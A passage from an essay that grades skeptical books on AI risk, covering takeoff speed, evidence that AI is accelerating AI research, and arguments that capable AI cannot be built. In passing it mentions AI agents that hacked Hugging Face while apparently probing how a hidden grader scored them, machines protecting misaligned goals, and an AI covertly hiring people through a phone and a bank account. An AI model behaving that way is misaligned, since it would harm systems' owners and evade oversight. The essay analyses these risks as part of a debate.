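Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine able to design a better one might take a week or forty years to do so, and each improvement might be larger or smaller than the one before. Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument as a question about returns, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

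### A model of the feedback

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *E* the total research effort that has gone into it so far, and suppose that

*S* = *E*ʳ

The exponent *r* measures how much research improves software. Suppose that AI does all the research and that software twice as good does research twice as fast.

To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, because the easy ideas go first. But the AI doing the work is now twice as fast, so

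time for this doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Everything depends on whether *r* is above or below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time until the software is about 1,000 times better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long as the last | 2 years and 5 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 5 years |
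| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 27 years |

At 1.4, growth keeps accelerating until the software becomes infinitely good after about 33 months, so something the model leaves out would have to stop it first. At 0.7, the software keeps improving, but research gets harder faster than the AI gets better at doing it.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a common method of estimating *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. Efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance.

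Some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. AI companies have been making their training runs larger every year, which makes those methods look better than they would on a fixed supply of chips. During a software explosion, the supply would be nearly fixed because software would improve much faster than anyone could build chip factories.

In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, one year's new algorithms are 3 times as efficient as the old ones by the usual calculation, but only 2.5 times as efficient when computing power is held fixed. Davidson considers the difference small, but it matters if *r* is close to 1. If research inputs grew 2.7-fold that year, the correction would lower *r* from 1.11 (log 3 ÷ log 2.7) to 0.92 (log 2.5 ÷ log 2.7), which would mean that progress slows down instead of accelerating. Davidson wants AI companies to publish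 the data that would settle the matter. Until they do, outsiders can't be confident whether *r* is above or below 1.

### Chips and experiments

In the model, research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training AI systems on expensive chips. If the number of researchers grew much faster than the supply of chips, they would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

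Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for this with a standard formula from economics that gives equal weight to researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments. Four times as much work on the same chips then yields only twice the progress. In the feedback model, with the supply of chips fixed, this changes the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one to 2^(1/*r* − 1/2). Doublings now get faster only if *r* is above 2. At 1.4, which produced an explosion in the simpler model, each doubling takes 1.16 times as long as the last.

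The equal weighting is assumed for convenience rather than measured. Companies also keep buying chips, and a better researcher might learn more from each experiment. Still, this is about the best place for a skeptic to start arguing against a fast takeoff.

Some people who expect an explosion want to use the same limit to delay it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and devote less of it to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that use at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year.

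### The ladder of generality

Of the skeptical books, *AI Snake Oil* makes the fullest case against a fast takeoff. In passages quoted by Understanding AI, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI can be divided into "general" and "not general". They describe the history of computing as a ladder. Early machines did one job, such as tabulating a census. General-purpose computers let people write new software for each task instead of building a new machine. With machine learning, people collected examples instead of writing the software, and today's language models often need only a description of the task in plain English.

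Narayanan and Kapoor compare progress in AI to climbing a ladder. They say nobody knows whether any of the thousands of current innovations will lead to the next rung, or how many rungs remain. They call artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "serious long-term possibility", but in 2024 they thought "we're not very high up on the ladder yet".

This contradicts the idea that *S* is one quantity that more research will steadily raise. If the next rung requires a new kind of idea, researchers could improve language models for years without reaching it. In the model, *r* would fall as researchers ran out of improvements to make on the present rung.

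This is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a confident date for AGI. But if nobody knows how many rungs are left, there might be only one, so the authors can't also be sure that we are low on the ladder. People have found every rung so far through research, so an AI that became good at research would be looking for the next one too.

### Seventy years of automated programming

Good's argument seems to require a moment when machines start to improve machines. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this moment passed long ago. The first programmers wrote in binary code, which was slow and error-prone, until compilers began to translate more readable languages into binary. Later tools automated more of the work, and a programmer can now set up a server in a few clicks instead of several hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI could not have reached its present stage if its development "weren't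 already heavily automated", and they treat AI that writes code as one more step in that automation.

On this view, machines have done part of the research for decades without an explosion, so there is no obvious reason to expect one now. Some observers share this view and see AI's growing role in AI research as a mundane extension of existing tools, while others see it as a step toward fully automated research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts considered both interpretations.

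The reviewer for Understanding AI takes the argument further than the book's quoted passages do, suggesting that by the time AGI arrives, AI research may be so automated that AGI can't speed it up much. But if a tool instantly does 90 percent of a job that used to take people 100 days, people still need 10 days for the rest. If the tool's share rises to 99 percent, the job takes one day. Automating the last few percent speeds up the job more than automating everything before them, because the remaining human work is what holds it back. Decades of partial automation are therefore weak evidence about what full automation would do, although researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

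Programmers with compilers also still had to choose what program to write. In the METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested whether current models can make judgments of that sort. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, some of their abilities kept growing exponentially on tasks with answers that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. For now, people still choose what to work on in AI research.

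### Learning from the real world

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more reasoning cannot replace gathering new knowledge. They write that most human knowledge "is tacit and cannot be codified", so beyond a certain point AI will improve only through "prolonged periods of learning from actual interactions with people". They add that much of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people, in fields from drug testing to tax policy.

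Their example is the self-driving car. By the late 2010s many companies had prototypes with basic driving abilities. Progress then slowed, because the cars had to learn to handle many rare situations that engineers could discover only on public roads. Waymo needed more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service, in Phoenix. A general AI would have to cope with the social world as well as the physical one. Pinker makes a similar point to Alexander about observing and experimenting.

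This adds a limit that the feedback model leaves out. If a drug trial needs to follow patients for five years, a cleverer researcher can design a better trial but can't shorten the five years.

The limit affects some fields far more than others, though. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned to play superhuman chess in hours because it could play against itself as fast as its chips allowed, and losing did no harm. AI research is somewhere between chess and driving, since a computer can test a piece of code in seconds but a large training run takes months. So a shortage of real-world data might hold back robot surgeons for decades but barely slow down an AI that improves AI.

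The amount of data that a task requires isn't fixed either. A teenager learns to drive in weeks, without a decade of trials in Phoenix, though the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning about roads, objects and other people, which is partly Narayanan and Kapoor's point. Better algorithms might get more from each mile of driving, and an AI researcher would be looking for them.

In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improvement might speed up progress in AI methods without limit, but argue that the effects on society would still be slow because people and companies take a long time to change how they work. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around them. This is a strong reply to predictions of sudden economic upheaval. It is weaker against an AI that can act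 before people have adopted it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did while still in testing.

### Exponential trends and inevitable machines

Becker's objection, as Wood reports it, comes from the history of technology. *More Everything Forever* spends many pages on exponential trends that slowed down or stopped, such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From this, according to Wood, Becker concludes that "AI superintelligence is imaginary". (Becker also argues that superintelligence would require copying the human brain, which is an objection to building it at all.)

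Becker is right that nothing physical grows exponentially forever, and the model's prediction of infinitely good software is a fair example of what goes wrong when people forget this. But knowing that a trend will end isn't enough to predict where it will end. Passenger travel got faster for a century and a half before levelling off with the jet airliner, at a speed far above the stagecoach's. AI progress could level off below human ability, near it or far above it, and nobody can tell which from the history of Moore's law.

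Moore's law also describes hardware, while a software explosion would happen with roughly the chips people already have. Becker's argument would be more relevant if it showed that algorithms were about to stop improving.

Wood replies that the exact shape of the curve doesn't matter, only whether progress reaches the point where AI can improve the design of further AI. That is a good answer to Becker, but Wood then treats this as a tipping point, which it might not be. If *r* is 0.7, AI could reach that point and still improve more slowly every year.

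Larson disputes only that true AI is inevitable. Good's "unquestionably" is a claim of inevitability, so Larson has a point against him. Even if someone builds a machine as clever as its designers, nothing guarantees that it will find the next improvement. Human beings, after all, have human-level intelligence and have never designed a more intelligent human being. (Larson's doubts about whether current AI can make the necessary kinds of inference are a separate matter.)

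An AI would have some advantages over people in improving itself. Developers can copy software a thousand times, change each copy slightly and keep the best, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Human researchers have also made AI much more capable year after year without becoming any cleverer themselves, and an AI as good as those researchers could presumably continue their work.

In any case, denying inevitability leaves most of the risk argument alone, since Carlsmith's version never treated catastrophe as inevitable.

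### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Companies now use AI for much of their research, and in late 2026 two of the largest produced evidence about whether it was speeding up that research.

Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. By then, AI wrote over 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The technology site Decrypt reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and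 organizational investment.

On November 29, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and its run of four Gemini 4 releases in about five weeks. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

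Both statements could be true. If ideas get harder to find, a lab needs ever more effort to keep up its usual pace. AI might supply that effort, and so be a major factor in progress that isn't accelerating. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, with AI as the latest in a long line of useful tools.

The evidence from Anthropic fits their view less well. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI and is confident that faster growth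 in training compute does not explain it.

Readers cannot check some of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Benchmark estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method of analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is directly relevant to the limits skeptics rely on, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

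Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90 percent, to April 2024. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so those changes can't explain the doubling since October 2025. But another new method might, which makes METR's 80 percent an important judgment that is unusually hard to check.

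Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Since researchers also depend on experiments, they would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the speed-up needed today might be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

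Cotra finds these numbers alarming and writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A skeptic could draw some comfort from the same numbers. If researchers who work ten times as fast produce only twice the progress, experiments and harder problems are slowing progress a great deal. A single doubling of the pace could also be either the start of an explosion or a one-time gain as AI takes over routine work. We could tell which by seeing whether the pace keeps rising over the next few years, once AI is already doing most of what it can.

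Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models that it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. The importance of algorithms counts against Becker's use of Moore's law, since a slowdown in chips would leave the main source of recent progress in place. But it doesn't show that AI found those algorithms, and people did most of the work for much of the period. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which supports the idea that the need to run experiments limits how fast that research can go.

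This evidence makes it hard to argue that AI contributes nothing new to AI research, but it does not yet show that *r* is high enough for an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of gradual automation has held up well at Google and less well at Anthropic.

### What a slow takeoff would change

Even if the skeptics are right about speed, the arguments from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and misalignment from training would still stand, because none of them depends on how quickly AI improves. A machine that becomes superhuman in 2053 rather than 2028 could have equally bad goals and the same reasons to protect them, and its training could have rewarded the same deceptions. In the model, with a value of 0.7, software becomes a thousand times better in 27 years.

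The extra time in a slow takeoff would give engineers many more chances to find a fault, fix it and see whether the fix worked on the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that bad systems fail early is therefore much stronger in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, and so are their proposals for audits, limited access and regulation.

A slow takeoff has a drawback too. Businesses, hospitals and governments would have spent decades building AI into their work before it clearly surpassed them, whereas in a fast takeoff the first superhuman system might exist in a single laboratory with few outside connections. Each new model would be only slightly more capable than the last, so there might never be an obvious moment to stop and reconsider. If the systems already in use had the wrong goals, they would have much of the access that a machine in a laboratory would need to seize.

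The time also helps only if people use it to work on the problem. Kaplan writes that, because of uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A skeptic who expects a slow takeoff has no reason to disagree, since the precaution would do little harm if an intelligence explosion never came.

### Grades on takeoff

The provisional grades rely on reviews, quoted passages or the author's later summary of the same arguments.

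| Book | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | 2 (provisional) | They accept that AI could improve AI and dispute the speed, using the ladder, the history of programming tools and the need for real-world data. Their later essay would earn a 3, because it considers what happens if AI methods do improve without limit. |
| Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | 2 (provisional) | He disputes the inevitability that Good's argument claims. |
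| Pinker, *Enlightenment Now* | 2 (provisional) | He argues that a machine has to learn by observing and experimenting, which limits how fast it can improve. |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | 1 (provisional) | By Wood's account, he treats the danger as if it required exponential growth to continue smoothly. |
| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | None | They deny that there is solid evidence of a path to the machine in question. |
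| Doctorow, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | None | He denies that more chips and data could produce a superintelligence, whether quickly or slowly. |
| Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* | None | They argue that no amount of time would be enough. |

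## Capability skepticism: the claim that such machines cannot be built

A slow takeoff only postpones the day when machines can outdo people. Some skeptics think that day will never come, or that nothing companies are doing now will bring it closer. If they are right, it doesn't matter what goals such machines would have.

### The "if" in the argument

The risk argument is conditional: *if* AI becomes capable enough, there is a serious chance of catastrophe. Writing C for "AI becomes capable enough",

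P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe | C)

Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and misalignment from training all concern the goals a powerful AI would pursue. Capability skeptics deny that such an AI can be built. If true, their claim answers the takeover argument, because an AI too weak to outmaneuver people can't take over, whatever other harm it does.

Arguing that capable AI cannot be built does not show that it would be safe if it were. Suppose a reader thinks capable AI would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a book persuades them that there is only a 1 percent chance anyone will build it. Their overall estimate is then 0.2 percent. If a surprising result later raises the 1 percent to 50, their overall estimate rises to 10 percent. A book that disputed only whether capable AI would be built has given them no reason to think the 20 percent was too high.

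### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith make the most sweeping denial, because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. They write in their foreword that it is not possible, "and this means: not ever", to engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of even a crow.

Slightly simplified, their argument runs:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least equals human intelligence, or copes with the human world about as well as people do.
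2. The only way to engineer it is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. In a review of the book for the philosophy journal *Dialectica*, Simon (2023) lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. For example, the system's parts and its boundaries with its surroundings change over time, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith (2024) classes the New York Stock Exchange and every family as complex systems, but not the solar system.

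Non-ergodicity is the feature of complex systems that matters most for machine learning. In a non-ergodic process, the average for one case over a long time differs from the average across many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example from Ole Peters, who writes on this problem in economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5 percent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with $100, a player with ten wins and ten losses has $35 after 20 rounds, while a few very lucky players raise the average to $265.

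Training adjusts a model to make its average error on *n* past examples small:

average error = (1/*n*) × Σ (error on each example)

A small average error on past examples reliably predicts small errors on future ones only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings never follow a single distribution, so success in training doesn't guarantee success afterward.

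That is true, but a lack of guarantees does not imply failure. Good restaurant reviews are useful even though they don't guarantee a good dinner. The gamble also shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to calculate. Landgrebe and Smith say the example is too simple to generalize to real complex systems, so premise 4 needs support beyond non-ergodicity.

### "Cannot now" and "cannot ever"

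William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, looks for that support and doesn't find it. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he separates the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim. They say they mean "impossible" in the sense that it is impossible to solve the halting problem, which would take a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing's result on that problem rests on a contradiction: if such a program existed, someone could write another that consulted it about itself and then did the opposite.

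Landgrebe and Smith do not contradict themselves in this way. They examine the known types of model, find each one inadequate, and argue that a better one would require a discovery more far-reaching than calculus. They add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith's proof consists of a survey of known methods and an appeal to two physicists, which is good evidence that the problem is hard.

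The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weak because a perpetual motion machine would break a known law of physics. Nature has never produced one, but it has produced intelligent animals such as crows.

Some of Landgrebe and Smith's opponents also claim too much. A common reply is that the brain is a physical system, a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, and so a computer can do whatever a brain does. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith point out that the second step is a conjecture. Even if it is true, a programmer would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody knows how to measure. They are right that this reply doesn't provide a way to build anything. But they describe their own position as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the necessary models, which sounds much more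 like a claim that such machines cannot be built now than that they can never be built.

### Whether the machine has to work like a brain

Premise 2 is the weakest, and it matters most to the risk argument. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing multiplication and emulates nothing about the child. Most AI researchers, he thinks, want only to simulate intelligence, in which case premises 3 to 5 could all be true without stopping them. (Landgrebe and Smith say that they consider and reject the alternatives to emulation later in the book.)

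Simon adds that "emulation" is ambiguous. Predicting where a particular hurricane will hit land requires an accurate model of that hurricane, whereas showing a realistic hurricane on a screen requires only a model that behaves as hurricanes do. Uploading a person's mind might require the first kind of accuracy, but building *an* intelligent machine would require only the second.

Landgrebe and Smith also make an argument that doesn't depend on copying the brain. They hold that the outside world is so complex that a machine with inexact predictions could not replace people there. Simon asks whether people cope with such complex systems themselves. If using flawed forecasts to evacuate a coast counts as coping with a hurricane, then flawed models are enough. If it doesn't, people can't cope either, and nobody can demand that a machine do so. Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving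 cars. Landgrebe and Smith want them to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but he would be satisfied if they had fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

The first premise of Carlsmith's risk argument also sets a relative standard, since it requires systems that outperform the best humans, not systems that predict perfectly. A machine competing with people would have to predict events only somewhat better than they do.

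In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain responds suitably to unfamiliar situations without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. They are strict materialists who don't credit the brain with any ability beyond physics, so by their account a physical object can cope with a complex world without a complete model of it. They say a computer can only run mathematical models, but nobody has shown that those models have to be complete.

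They also deny that a machine could "will" a takeover, but the risk argument only requires a machine to choose actions that serve a goal, as a chess program does. So the denial doesn't seem to give them the second defense that capability skeptics usually lack.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In his 2024 paper, Smith writes that narrow AI has been "(and we believe will forever be)" unable to succeed at settling disputes, managing companies, commanding special forces, interpreting medical scans or any task that involves creativity. He also argues that AI models built to advance science will fail because science depends on personal judgment that nobody can turn into rules. His examples include the pure mathematician's urge to explore abstract structures for their own sake.

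On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

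Williams's headline credits the mathematician, while the headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) supports dividing the credit. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Smith could say that the personal judgment was Alpöge's, but he could no longer say that AI has had no success at creative work.

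The proof also avoids Landgrebe and Smith's best criticism of the evidence for AI progress. Their 2026 paper shows how far test scores can mislead. In February, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software engineering. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found that 59.4 percent had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored more than 70 percent on this test, but at first scored only about 23 percent on a newer one built partly to prevent such memorization. The newer tasks were also longer and harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't show that models lack the ability.

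Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training data. But no model could have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one, and Williams thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

Their remaining claim is about open-ended environments. Their book attributes AI's success at Go to the game's fixed rules, and they could say the same of mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. A machine that can prove theorems may still be hopeless at running a hospital. That reply has some force, but success is also easy to judge in several dangerous tasks. Someone breaking into a computer can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were quite good at breaking in.

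Landgrebe and Smith argue that runaway self-improvement is impossible because a self-improving machine would at first need to persuade people to help it with very complicated projects, and only an AGI could do so. The systems that beat champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were not AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. Persuading someone in a text chat about politics is a much smaller task than recruiting people for such projects, but unlike mathematics, it does involve talking to people who say unpredictable things.

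### The inference that machines lack

Larson makes a narrower claim, about current AI methods. According to Landgrebe and Smith's summary of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he leaves open whether human-level AI will ever arrive but says "no one has the slightest clue" how to build it. His main reason concerns three kinds of inference.

If we know that a dog always barks at strangers, we can deduce that it will bark when a stranger comes to the door. If we have heard it bark at forty strangers, we can conclude by induction that it barks at strangers in general. If we hear it bark in the night and guess that a stranger is outside, we are using what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. The guess is reasonable but could be wrong, because the dog might be barking at a cat.

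Larson associates deduction with older, rule-based AI and induction with machine learning. He thinks abduction is at the core of human intelligence and complains that "no one is working on it—at all". Other skeptics and critics disagree. Rapaport cites work on abductive logic going back to the 1990s. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that AI researchers, whom they consider thoroughly opportunistic, would have ignored a promising route, and suspect that every attempt has failed.

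The risk argument does depend on abduction, the ability to guess at hidden causes that Larson focuses on. A machine without it would be bad at science and worse at conspiring. It couldn't work out why a password had stopped working, or what a suspicious engineer had noticed. If current methods couldn't produce abduction at all, they couldn't produce the machine Carlsmith describes.

But Larson's book came out in 2021, and the evidence has changed since then. The July agents seem to have been trying mainly to work out how an unseen grader was scoring them, which is a search for a hidden cause. Finding a proof also takes a lot of guessing about what might work, even though checking one is pure deduction. However, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, so models still seem weak at deciding which questions are worth answering. Larson's objection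 is now more convincing as a claim that machines guess well in some areas and badly in others, which is a matter of degree and may change from year to year.

### Text with no mind behind it

Bender and Hanna think chatbots have no understanding that could be improved. A passage reproduced in *"The AI Con" Con* calls ChatGPT "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of *The AI Con*, they describe the technology as a parlor trick that works because of how people use language. When we interpret what someone says, they argue, we draw on what we know about the speaker to guess what they mean. We do the same with a chatbot's text, so we imagine a mind that isn't there.

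In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. Even then, people readily treated the program as though it had thoughts of its own. This alarmed Weizenbaum, who spent the rest of his life criticizing AI.

This is an excellent reason not to judge a machine by how its conversation feels, but it doesn't apply to results that people can check without a conversation. The people who ran the Riemann proof through a checker didn't have to imagine a mind behind it, and the checking program has no social instincts that could mislead it.

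"Souped-up autocomplete" describes the task developers first train a language model on, but it doesn't limit what the model has to learn in order to do that task well. A model that reliably predicts what comes after "3,847 × 962 =" has to multiply, or do something that gives the same answers. The reviewer also objects that Bender and Hanna look only at text prediction and overlook what models gain from reinforcement learning.

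Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reach a similar conclusion from their own premises. They write that a machine can at best partially emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. A forecast doesn't produce rain, but an invasion fleet is still better off with one. The risk argument requires a machine to understand only in the sense that its predictions and plans work. Bender and Hanna may well be right that chatbots lack understanding in some further sense, perhaps an inner experience of meaning, but the danger doesn't depend on it.

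Doctorow compares adding chips and data to a word-guessing program with breeding horses in the hope that one will give birth to a locomotive. This is a fair objection to forecasts that only extrapolate a trend, because one kind of thing need not turn into another however much it improves. But AI companies also improve their algorithms, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to those improvements. Language models, unlike horses, can also help to design their successors, and they now do a good deal of the work of AI research.

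The locomotive is an awkward example for capability skeptics in general. It pulls more than a horse, even though its inventors didn't need to understand a horse's muscles and it has none of a horse's inner life.

### Vague words and missing scales

Some skeptics say the question of whether AI will become as intelligent as people has no clear meaning. Bender and Hanna object that the term "AI" covers several unrelated kinds of automation, including software that screens job applicants, recommends films, transcribes speech or generates pictures. They argue that giving all of these one name makes each seem cleverer than it is. They also call AGI "poorly defined", and a reviewer quotes them as saying that general intelligence has no accepted definition.

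The skeptics are right that the single name "AI" causes confusion. A bank can't use a success in translation to judge software that predicts who will repay a loan. Their advice to ask exactly what a product automates is good, and anyone who announces a date for AGI should say what would count as its arrival. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the view, from a commentary in *Nature*, that AGI has already arrived because language models meet the standard by which we recognize general intelligence in people. Two sides could agree on what the models can do and still disagree about whether they are AGI.

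But something can be dangerous even if the word for it is vague. As the reviewer says, philosophers have no agreed definition of knowledge, yet people know things. The risk argument can also be made without the disputed words. In Bender and Hanna's preferred vocabulary, it is about a single system that automates planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific research. Someone can still deny that this will happen, but they can't claim not to understand what it means.

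According to Wood, Becker's *More Everything Forever* treats the idea of superintelligence as if it assumed that all intelligence comes down to one number, like the "g" (for general intelligence) that some psychologists infer from test scores. Wood replies by imagining a chimpanzee who reassures the others that they will remain in control of their own future, because no single number measures all the ways in which humans supposedly outperform them. This is a good reply because one side can win a contest by being better at the abilities that decide it, even if it is worse at others and no single scale covers them all.

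Wood also reports Becker's view that superintelligence would require understanding the brain completely and copying it in minute detail. Scientists are a long way from that. Brain scanning has improved slowly, and there is evidence that single neurons do significant computation of their own and that other brain cells contribute to intelligence. Even if all of this is true, it may not matter, because developers trained today's models without a map of the brain. Becker's view is Landgrebe and Smith's second premise without the mathematics, and the Riemann proof counts against it more directly than against any other claim in the skeptical books.

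### Work that takes hands

A list of tasks can replace a vague word. Smith describes how the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did this in 2024, after Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass the smartest human by 2025. Marcus offered Musk a $1 million bet, which Musk did not take, that by the end of 2025 AI would be unable to do several things ordinary people can do, such as babysit in an unfamiliar house, care for a frail old person or learn to ride a mountain bike through a forest.

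Smith points out that these tasks depend on practical knowledge, which people learn by doing and often can't put into words. Machines are much further behind here than in mathematics or programming. That is some comfort, because a machine that can't repair a pump or wire a factory depends on people who can, and who may refuse to help.

A person with a telephone and a bank account can have a house built without learning to lay a brick, and an AI with the same two things might do likewise. The people it hired might not know whom they were working for. Whether an AI could get a telephone and a bank account depends on security and on how carefully people supervise it, rather than on what machines can learn.

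Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out general AI, and their case against catastrophe rests mainly on keeping capable systems from gaining power. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may force them to revise a forecast, but it doesn't weaken the case for limiting an AI's access to bank accounts.

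## Burden of proof: whether the risk is too speculative to act on

Several skeptical writers argue that the people who predict catastrophe haven't made their case, and that governments shouldn't act until they do. This argument doesn't require a skeptic to show that dangerous AI is impossible.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution loses, because jailing an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one. With a new drug the manufacturer loses, because regulators would rather delay a good drug than approve a harmful one. Where the burden falls depends on which mistake would be worse, and with AI, people disagree about that too.

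### What makes a claim extraordinary

Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios "thin", even "nonexistent", on page 156 of *The AI Con*. In the opening pages, they describe p(doom) estimates as "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". According to the hostile review *"The AI Con" Con*, they also call catastrophe from AI an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. The reviewer questions whether the claim is extraordinary, since companies are already building very intelligent machines and have enormous incentives to make them useful.

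The demand for extraordinary evidence has a sound basis in probability theory:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true)

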